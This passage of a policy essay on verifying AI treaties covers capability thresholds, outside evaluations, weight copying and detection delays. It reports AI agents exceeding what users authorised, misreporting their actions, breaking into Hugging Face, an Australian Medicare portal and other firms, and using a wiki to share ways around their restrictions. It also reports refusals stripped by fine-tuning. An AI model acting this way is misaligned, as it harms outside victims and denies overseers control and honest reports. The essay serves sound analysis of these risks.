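A high score can also mislead if the model has seen the answers. One of OpenAI's cyber tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far it can turn them into attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thinks Astra's training data may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor and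 found two previously unknown flaws.

### Lines that companies drew for themselves

No treaty yet sets a line of this kind, but companies do. OpenAI's policy puts a model at its Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this was the company's first such finding.

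The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, let it run up to 64 subagents at once, and offered no advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the real product's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to produce an attack on the official release. The kernel attack took no more than 12 hours. The announcement of 1 September did not mention the weaker first copy, but the system card did two days later.

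Irregular, an outside security company, found weaker capabilities. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while the previous model solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two findings may be compatible, since the targets and the time allowed probably differed. But an inspectorate that had only Irregular's results might have cleared the model. The definition also refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI described two. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which makes sense for a company deciding how many safeguards to add. A government that accused another of a breach on this evidence would have to defend its case against hostile scrutiny.

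Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI withheld the product names and attack details because the makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. Once Astra was on sale, anyone could test the public version, but in OpenAI's own evaluation it completed only 2.4% of requests for a demonstration attack. With the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, it completed 92%. In August, before the model's release, almost nobody outside the company would have known anything without its statement.

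Anthropic's lines on chemical and biological weapons are harder to apply. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons and depends on whether a model can replace rare human expertise. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It wrote of a similar model, Claude Mythos 5.1, that it was difficult to say "with full confidence" whether any model passes CB-1. Anthropic cannot be sure whether a model has crossed its own line, even though it has the weights and every version of the model it wants. It adds the safeguards despite this doubt, which is a reasonable precaution for a company to take with its own product. The same doubt would make it hard to justify punishing a foreign government.

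The CB-2 judgment rests heavily on the opinions of experts who worked with the models. They found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misreported research because it relied on abstracts, and made mistakes that non-specialists missed. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers examined the public evidence for that earlier model, which had similar weaknesses, and agreed that it was probably below the line. They objected that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three advising on chemical weapons. They also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. For a task on RNA sequences, people had two to three hours and the model had about $50 worth of text, which the reviewers estimated gave the people two to ten times the resources. Anthropic had disclosed no outside evaluation of this risk.

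The definition of CB-2 has also changed. It used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The change appeared in the documents for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, and Anthropic called it a clarification. In June, Anthropic called its finding that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, according to the copy in *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic added that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which would have been harder to reconcile with the old wording. Outsiders can make this comparison only because Anthropic publishes its policy and its findings. They can buy access to Opus 5.5 and question it, but Anthropic's filters are designed to block the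 answers that would show whether the model has reached CB-1.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because of its behaviour in internal tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had to balance persistence on difficult tasks against the risk of unauthorised actions. Outsiders could not check the results because they did not have the model. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the public would have seen at most a missed release, which has many ordinary explanations. Shelving a release also does not delete the weights, so a ban on possessing such a model would still be broken.

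OpenAI and Anthropic announce these findings under policies that require them to add safeguards and then let them continue. If a treaty banned models at the Critical level, a company that announced such a finding would be admitting a breach. Companies would then have a reason to test less thoroughly, or to stop at the first result that showed no breach, so outsiders might learn less under the ban.

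### What outside evaluators can establish

Outside evaluators can correct for some of this. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. By late 2026 both were testing models before release, with the developers' permission.

METR tested Opus 5.5's ability to do AI research, and Anthropic reports that the findings were consistent with its own conclusion that the model had not crossed its line for automated research. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic would expect a model able to replace those staff to score 85%. It also looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress because of AI. METR can test a model, but measuring how fast a company's research is going requires access to the company's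 records.

AISI put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The first result is good evidence that the tendency exists, at least in simulation. The second suggests clear instructions help, but AISI cautioned that it had tested only a small range of undesired behaviours. Apollo Research, another outside group, had three days with the model and did not regard its low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

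Evaluators also depend on the developer to give them the right file. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, and METR received a version of Mythos 5.1 similar to the final one. Inspectors with access could compute a hash of the tested file, a short code derived from its entire contents, and compare it with the hash of the model in use. Changing a single weight changes the hash. Scher and Thiergart want evaluations to include a check that the code and weights are the same in testing and in use. They add that evaluation science is still so young that many important properties may remain unverifiable even with this check. Comparing hashes would reveal changes to a declared model, but not whether they mattered, and it would not reveal undeclared copies.

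### Small changes and silent copies

Altering a model takes far less computing than creating it. As a rule of thumb, training needs about

6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Someone who already has the weights can change the model's behaviour by training it a little more on selected examples, known as fine-tuning. Ten million tokens of examples would take about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 70 minutes of work for one H100 at the rate used earlier. One H100 has too little memory for the uncompressed weights, so the job needs either several chips or a compressed copy of the model.

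In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that they had removed most of the refusals from a Meta chat model of this size by compressing its weights and fine-tuning it on one graphics chip for less than $200. Such fine-tuning mostly brings out or redirects abilities the model already has, so a developer who wants a large new ability would usually still need a large training run, which monitors might notice. A developer could break a rule that a model must refuse certain requests without such a run.

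The work may also soon need few people. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a single H100 GPU and five hours to improve a small open model, without anyone directing the steps. A model can also become more capable with no change to its weights, because users find better prompts or connect it to better tools, so a file that passed inspection one year could exceed the limit the next.

Copying a model is easier still. Seventy billion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Nuclear inspectors can weigh a declared stock of plutonium and notice that some is missing, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which the company had offered only to approved researchers, appeared as a public download about a week after Meta announced the model. Outsiders learned of the leak because someone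 posted the weights openly, and they would have had nothing to notice if a spy had kept the copy private.

A developer can monitor its own systems for theft. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of the saved versions of its models among its precautions, and the system card adds limits on outgoing data and monitoring for stolen weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one well-secured data center and watching that building closely. These measures protect a company from thieves and might leave a record if a theft succeeded. They do much less for a foreign government that suspects the company, or the company's government, of copying the weights, because the suspects would control the records.

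### Turning the line into a duty

One answer is to require something visible instead of forbidding the hidden property. The rule on tankers' ballast tanks worked this way. An AI rule could require developers to test each model for listed abilities, report the results, and log training runs and who had access to the weights. Some laws already do part of this. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Anyone can see the breach if a company sells a model without publishing a report.

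Reports also let outsiders challenge a company's tests. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 could question the $50 allowance because Anthropic had described the test. It is easier, too, to prove that a report is false than that a model has dangerous abilities. An employee needs only the test result and the report to show that a company left the result out, but would need experts and weeks of experiments to show that a model could help make a new weapon.

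A duty to test is only as good as the tests, however, and tests become outdated quickly. In the Astra card, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for the most dangerous biological abilities. In one of them, early versions of the model had picked up the number of correct answers from a label the testers had left in the software. OpenAI says it was difficult to set thresholds for the replacements, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A treaty that named particular tests would need revising every few months, but members of the chemical weapons ban took decades to add Novichok to its lists.

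Governments could instead leave the choice of tests to developers and require an overall assessment of the risk. *RSP Evaluations*, an outsider's notes on Anthropic's policy, reports that the company has moved in this direction. The version adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on general judgments of risk, which the company publishes in regular reports. Outsiders can easily see whether a report exists, but a general judgment would be much harder for them to contradict than a score.

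Logs are limited too, because a forbidden change can take very little computation. If the operator of a site with 100,000 H100s could account for 99.9% of their work over 90 days, the remaining 0.1% would still be enough for about 185,000 fine-tuning runs of the size described above. Logs can therefore help to show that nobody secretly trained a new frontier model, but they cannot rule out changes to an existing one.

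The duty also needs a trigger that outsiders can see. A product launch works for companies that sell their models, and chip purchases or a large power supply might work for those that do not. A government with a secret project could register the building and file false reports. The Soviet Union took part in the yearly information exchange under the Biological Weapons Convention while Biopreparat continued its weapons work.

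## Breaches that come to light by themselves

A breach can become known without inspectors or sensors if the violator announces it or someone it harms complains. If most breaches came out in these ways, governments could police even hidden AI work with much less monitoring than the last two sections suggest.

### The gene-edited twins

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, tried to make children who would resist HIV. His team edited human embryos to disable CCR5, a gene the virus relies on to enter cells, and implanted some of them. Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 forbade this but carried no criminal penalty. Twin girls were born in October 2018, before any authority had acted.

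Several people outside the team could have raised the alarm, but nobody told the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that three Stanford scientists, William Hurlbut, Matthew Porteus and Stephen Quake, had extensive contact with He Jiankui, and that they and others knew or strongly suspected what he intended. "Many people knew, many people encouraged him," Hurlbut told the Associated Press a year later (Medical Xpress, 2019). Rumours also reached the organisers of a summit on human genome editing, due to open in Hong Kong on 27 November 2018. *Henry T Greely on He Jiankui's CRISPR babies* quotes one organiser, Robin Lovell-Badge, who recalled hearing them about a month beforehand. China's health commission and He's university said afterwards that they had known nothing.

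He meant to reveal the births himself, with as much publicity as possible. His team had sent a manuscript to a leading journal, and he had given exclusive interviews to an Associated Press reporter, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. MIT Technology Review later reported that the journal was *Nature*, which requires authors to register human trials in a public database before they submit. On 8 November He posted a description of the trial in a Chinese registry, with genetic data on the twins. MIT Technology Review found the documents and published the story on 25 November, two days before the summit opened. He announced the births the next day. Sixth Tone's *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* reported that the registry rejected his application because of gaps in the consent process and the research design. The twins had already been born when he applied.

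In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. By then officials had seized his laboratory records and the remaining embryos. A third edited child had also been born, from a pregnancy already under way when he spoke at the summit. *Making sense of it all*, an article on the ethics of the case, argues that his confidants might have prevented the births by speaking out earlier. That seems plausible for the twins, since some of them knew of his plans well in advance.

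The scandal also changed the rules. China soon proposed new regulations on gene editing, and a World Health Organization panel called for a registry of gene-editing research in humans, according to headlines in The Scientist. Implanting edited embryos has been a crime in China since 2021. The weakness of a registry is that it contains only what researchers choose to enter, and He Jiankui registered his trial because he wanted to publish.

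If he had wanted edited children but no credit for them, he would have written no manuscript, filed no registry entry and talked to no reporter. He would also have had less reason to consult scientists abroad, so fewer people could have started rumours. A doctor would have seen two ordinary babies. A DNA test would have shown unusual changes in CCR5, but only to someone with a reason to examine that gene and compare it with the parents'. Unless clinic staff or the other couples in the trial had talked, the editing would probably have stayed secret for years, perhaps permanently.

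Some people who seek credit give more warning than He Jiankui did. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said publicly that he planned to implant edited embryos, and the Russian health ministry called this premature. A fertility clinic that sold gene editing would want customers but not publicity, so it would have no reason to publish, though its customers might talk. After the scandal, several clinics reportedly asked He for advice.

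### Announcing an achievement

AI companies also have good reasons to announce what they have built. A better model attracts customers and recruits, and raises the price that investors will pay. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, a month after claiming a result on the equations of fluid flow with the same model. Without these announcements, outsiders would have known little about what the model could do. But OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and nobody can tell from the manuscripts when the model first became able to write them.

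An announcement may come long after the achievement. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model from the same family was already running in a test on 19 July, more than six weeks earlier. He Jiankui implanted the twins' embryos at least half a year before anyone published the story.

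Some models would never have been announced. OpenAI's report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model. Only a few OpenAI employees used this model, and the company did not intend it for the public, according to CyberScoop. It seems to be the "highly persistent" model that OpenAI began training on 11 June and described publicly in August. If a rule had forbidden training such a model, the breach would have begun in June, and outsiders would have learned of it only because the model attacked someone. Anthropic likewise mentioned an unnamed research model in July because that model had broken into a company's systems.

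A serious ban would also weaken the motive to announce a breach. He Jiankui expected praise, and told the summit that he was proud of his work. A company that announced a forbidden model would expect prosecution and the loss of customers, and it could still profit by privately using the model to speed up its research or write the software it sells. Violators are therefore most likely to announce breaches when a rule is new, disputed or weakly enforced. They are least likely to do so when everyone takes the rule seriously, unless they misjudge how people will react, as He did.

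### How the AI incidents of 2026 came out

In 2026 several companies' AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into computers they had no permission to use. No AI treaty forbade this, but the incidents show how such acts become known and how long that takes.

In the best-known case, the victim noticed the breach. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that AI agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and that the company cut off their access on 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses an OpenAI presentation to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July, while investigating a break-in on its own network,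 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the attackers were its own agents, and it told the public the next day.

OpenAI's staff had noticed earlier signs without seeing how serious they were. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages on an improvised board and reaching the internet without permission, Axios reported. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI cleaned up the service, but within four days the agents had found another way to communicate.

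OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. In one incident, a model had put a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The registry's security systems removed it automatically, but nobody traced it to Anthropic.

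Irregular, the testing firm involved in Anthropic's incidents, also ran the tests in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Irregular says it told the labs concerned in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google informed the three companies and federal authorities but decided not to tell the public, on the grounds that the model had done no damage (Gulf News, *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*). Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

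The Australian government learned of the breach about twelve weeks after it happened. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California), an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traced what followed from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to notify the government, and then wrote to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it on 24 September and said investigators would also ask why the government's own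 systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

In another case, AI agents began filling an obscure German programming wiki with pages on 11 May. The administrator took the pages for spam and deleted about 100 a day while the agents added about 400, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. In late August, outside researchers searching the web for stray agents found more than 15,000 edits. The agents had used the site to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

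The researchers attributed the activity to OpenAI partly because about half the accounts had names that suggested it and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither clue is strong, since anyone can choose such a name and many companies rent Microsoft's computers. The researchers also saw OpenAI employees visit the site repeatedly. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had known for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*. When the findings came out, OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents were its own.

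The table measures each delay from the start of the breach. Google and Anthropic gave only the month of their earliest incidents, so those delays are ranges.

| Breach | Who found it | Time until someone identified it | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July | The victim, then OpenAI | 2 days for the attack, 9 for the culprit | 5 days for the attack, 10 for the culprit |
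| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, from old records | About 8 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Anthropic's three, from April | Anthropic, from old records | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 13 to 17 weeks |
| Google's three, May | Reported to Google by Irregular | 8 to 12 weeks | 16 to 20 weeks |
| German wiki, from 11 May | Outside researchers, and reportedly OpenAI before them | About 15 weeks | Nearly 17 weeks |

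Hugging Face is the only victim known to have recognised an attack for what it was. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had missed the intrusions, and so had the Australian government. These three cases are weak evidence about victims in general, because if victims noticed half of all such intrusions, three victims would all miss theirs one time in eight.

The incidents are also linked. OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the attack only when Hugging Face told it that the stolen credentials were already cancelled, and OpenAI's announcement then led to Anthropic's review. The Anthropic breaches had gone unexamined in the company's records for up to three months or more. If OpenAI had not made the connection, or had not announced it, they might have stayed unknown for much longer. As Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*,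 Hugging Face published a detailed account of the attack on 27 July, when OpenAI had offered only seven bullet points. A victim usually has less reason than a culprit to withhold details.

In most of the cases, the evidence was in the files of the company responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their files because their agents had done something the companies did not want. A company that had ordered an attack would not search for proof of it. The incidents therefore show how accidental breaches are discovered, and deliberate ones would probably stay hidden longer.

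Companies also decide how far to look. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The wiki episode fell outside that period, and OpenAI said the episode was unrelated to Hugging Face. Four people told Reuters that attempts inside OpenAI to widen the investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged the investigation. Disclosure was at the companies' discretion, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* noted, so nobody could require OpenAI to look further or publish what it found. Australia has since promised to make such reports compulsory.

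Monitoring shortened the delay where companies used it. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI began monitoring its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. OpenAI told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another intrusion, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, credited the alarm (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026)).

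### Breaches that are missing from the list

We can learn very little from the delays in the table about how many breaches are missing from it. A list drawn up in December 2026 can include a breach from May only if it came out within seven months. Suppose a hidden breach is equally likely to come out in any month. If breaches took four months on average to come out, about 83% of those from May would be known by December, after an average delay of 2.5 months. If they took two years on average, only about 25% would be known, after an average delay of 3.3 months. Someone who saw only the known cases could hardly tell the two situations apart.

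The known cases are also unrepresentative, and more time would not correct this. Most come from people and companies that have something to gain from attention or a reputation for openness to protect. Anthropic, for example, used its announcement to encourage other laboratories to run similar reviews and to explain why its incidents were less worrying than OpenAI's. Journalists could question Google because it has a press office and customers who read the news.

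A secret state programme has the opposite incentive, because publicity would warn rivals and invite a response. It needs no customers or outside investors, and the state can imprison employees who talk, as the Soviet Union did. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, and its government confirmed this only in 1993, after dismantling them. This was not a breach, because South Africa did not join the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1991. But it shows that a government can keep secret an achievement that a company would have advertised.

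Governments sometimes want rivals to know what weapons they have, because a secret weapon can't deter anyone. North Korea announces its nuclear tests for roughly this reason. A state that trained a forbidden AI model might do the same if it wanted to frighten its rivals. If it wanted the model for spying, for cyberattacks or for overtaking them, it would gain more by staying quiet. If it broke a rule about model weights or internal research, nobody outside would suffer a visible effect that could reveal the breach until the state used the model.

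## Whether detection comes before irreversible harm

Investigators of the AI break-ins of 2026 took between two days and about four months to find out what had happened. Detection is soon enough if it leaves other governments time to act before a violator can do irreversible harm. Treaty negotiators and nuclear inspectors have both tried to say how much time that is.

### How soon is soon enough

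Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation when the INF talks began, gave the best-known answer in a speech in December 1987, a week after the two sides signed the treaty. The CIA's declassified *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988) reproduces it. Nitze wanted the United States to find out in time to respond if the Soviet Union passed the limits "in any militarily significant way". He admitted that nobody could guarantee finding every hidden missile, but he thought a secret force would have little military value because the Soviet Union could not test the missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing.

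American officials disagreed about how many SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union had. Moscow had declared 650. According to a newspaper report in the same file, the defense secretary had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate.

In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they were confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The Reagan administration thought this too lax because it expected the Soviet Union to break rules even without military gain, and thought that ignoring those breaches would be politically damaging. Its standard of "effective" verification therefore covered such breaches too. In practice, officials defending a treaty before the Senate applied much the same test under either name.

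Both standards assume that a government will use the warning it gets. The Congressional Research Service notes that a treaty can be called verifiable even if the United States could not or would not respond to a breach, and many analysts at the time thought it would not. Governments that take longer to decide whether a breach has occurred have less time left to respond. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, calls the response probably the weakest part of verification and wants governments to settle compliance disputes quickly.

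The International Atomic Energy Agency has a narrower task, so the timeliness of its detection is easier to quantify. Its inspectors check that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, whereas treaties like the INF let states check each other's weapons. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) finds that people who apply nuclear ideas to AI often switch between these two kinds of verification without noticing.

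The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts, assuming it has already built the workshops and tested all the other components. The 2001 edition set goals for how quickly inspectors should notice a loss.

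| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

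The agency may accept longer delays in a state where it has concluded that everything is declared. When inspectors plan how much declared material to measure, they aim for either a 90% or a 20% chance of detecting a loss, depending on the case, and usually accept a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

Cochran (2005) writes in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that an advisory group proposed the original figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines. He thought 7 to 10 days was a reasonable time for turning metal into bomb parts, since he estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He was puzzled that the detection goal was a month. A state that took plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the next one.

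Cochran also thought a month was too short for diplomacy to stop the work. Even if inspectors noticed the loss at once, the agency's staff would not have time to prepare a report for its board before the parts were ready. He added that the agency inspected less often than its own goals required, and that a competent state could make a bomb with about an eighth of the official quantities.

### A model of warning time

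A simple model shows how these delays combine. Let T be the number of days from the first trace of a breach to its completion, R the number of days other governments need to respond, and D the average number of days monitors take to notice. Monitors have to notice within the first T − R days, because a later warning leaves too little time for the response. If they have the same chance of noticing on each day that the breach continues, the chance that they notice in time is

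P = 1 − e^(−(T − R)/D)

when T is greater than R, and zero otherwise.

If governments need 30 days to respond and monitors take 60 days on average to notice a breach, the chance of catching a breach that takes 90 days to complete in time to stop it is 63%. For a 60-day breach the chance is 39%. For a 30-day breach it is zero, even though monitors would notice about 39% of those breaches before they were complete.

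Better sensors help most against slow breaches. For a 90-day breach, halving D to 30 days raises the chance from 63% to 86%, while halving R to 15 days raises it only to 71%. For a 30-day breach, halving D makes no difference, but halving R raises the chance from zero to 22%.

Thirty days is also optimistic for R, because the response includes checking the evidence, persuading other governments and stopping the work. In 2013, about five months passed between the first allegations of chemical attacks in Syria and the arrival of United Nations inspectors, a delay that Ifft cites as a warning. If R were 150 days, nobody could stop a 90-day breach, even if monitors noticed it immediately.

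### How long a forbidden training run takes

Many of the training runs that the proposed treaties would forbid could finish in less than 30 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose that they achieve 40% of that rate, compared with about 34% in Meta's published figures for its largest Llama 3 model. One chip would then perform about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 29,000 chip-days. The earlier estimates of the chips needed at a 90-day site used the full rate, so they would be two and a half times as high at 40%.

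| Training run (FLOP) | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10^27 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

If R is 30 days and the run itself is the first trace, no monitoring system could give enough warning of a run that takes 29 days or less. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would finish a 10^24 run in three days or less and a 10^25 run in 29 days or less. Only the 10^27 limit would leave time to respond, and that margin would shrink. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a run equivalent to today's 10^27 would need about 10^26 two years from now, which 100,000 chips could finish in 29 days.

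The sums also show why Scher and colleagues want such a low limit on chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster they would allow there, would take about five years to complete a 10^24 FLOP run but only 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level above which the draft requires approval and monitoring.

A hundred hidden chips would take 290 days to reach 10^24. A site that small could pass for an ordinary building, so D would be much longer than 60 days. If monitors took five years on average to find it, they would have about a 13% chance of catching the run in time.

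A government could also break the rule openly by throwing the inspectors out of a declared site and starting a run. Cochran describes the nuclear version, in which a state takes over an inspected enrichment plant and reconfigures it to make bomb material. Inspectors would know at once, so D would be close to zero, but other governments would still need enough time to respond. A site with a million H100-equivalents, about the size of the one in Abilene, would finish a 10^24 run in 42 minutes, a 10^25 run in seven hours and a 10^27 run in 29 days. To stop a run that short, other governments would need a method prepared in advance, such as chips that work only with current permission.

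### Finding the building or the chips first

Monitors would have much more time if they could detect a plant's construction as well as its operation. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study of a small, crude plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. It would take four to six months to get running but would produce its first 10 kilograms of plutonium about a week after starting. Under the model, monitors who could detect only the plant's operation would have no chance of doing so in time. If they could also detect its construction, with the same R and D, their chance would be between 80% and 93%.

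The difference would be larger for AI. Suppose a government needed a year to build a site for 10,000 chips and then trained a 10^24 FLOP model there in three days. Even if monitors took a year on average to notice such a project, they would have a 60% chance of noticing it at least 30 days before the run ended. They would have no chance of giving that much warning if the first trace appeared when the run started.

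Baker and colleagues suggest tracking purchases of a data center's other specialised parts as well as its chips, since suppliers may announce these sales publicly or disclose them privately to monitors. They also suggest that inspectors compare a building with its declared design, as nuclear inspectors do, so that an operator could not put undeclared chips in a hidden room. News reports and social media posts might also reveal construction, especially if inspectors could then visit the site.

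Power use is a less dependable clue. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A government with such reactors might power a hidden site without using the public grid. Monitors might still notice the reactor's construction or the digging for an underground site, but Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for detecting underground digging may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction.

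The warning disappears if the violator already has the building and the chips. A government that hid 10,000 chips before signing an agreement could wait until it wanted the model, and other governments would then have three days to detect the training run. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with enrichment plants. Cochran quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year would probably need less than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 H100s, and a footprint of about 500 square metres. Once such a plant exists, inspectors have to find it to detect its output, however often the agency checks declared material. But the plant would take a year to produce one significant quantity, whereas the 10,000 chips would need days to produce the model.

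### What can be undone

Late detection does less harm if governments can reverse the breach. A country keeps what it learns from a secret nuclear test, but it still has to build warheads from plutonium or uranium. Its rivals can respond during that time, for example by resuming their own tests.

A stockpile buildup is easier to reverse. Ifft reports that states have a great deal of experience in destroying missiles, launchers and bombers under agreed procedures, and that satellites can observe crews blowing up a silo or cutting up a bomber. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that when New START lapsed in February 2026, American and Russian strategic weapons were left without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. The two governments could still agree to a new limit, because the missiles and bombers can still be counted.

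Destroying declared weapons does not prove that none remain. Inspectors in Iraq took a long time to convince people that no Scud missiles were left, although Ifft notes that they had unlimited access and that a Scud is hard to overlook. Hidden missiles deteriorate, though, and the Congressional Research Service argued in 2011 that any missiles Russia had hidden before the first START treaty took effect would be aging and probably poorly maintained.

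A copy of an AI model's weights does not deteriorate, and it is much easier to hide than a missile. Inspectors could check by its hash that a copy was the forbidden model and watch an operator erase it, but they could not show that it was the last copy. If the model had been on 20 systems and inspectors were 99% sure, independently for each system, that no copy had left it, they would be only 82% sure that no copy had left any of them. If the government had already lied about the training run, inspectors would seldom have grounds for even that much confidence.

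A successful ban could make a stolen copy of a model more valuable. A stolen model normally becomes outdated as other developers release better ones, but if an agreement held everyone else's models at their current level, the hidden copy would keep its advantage for as long as the agreement worked.

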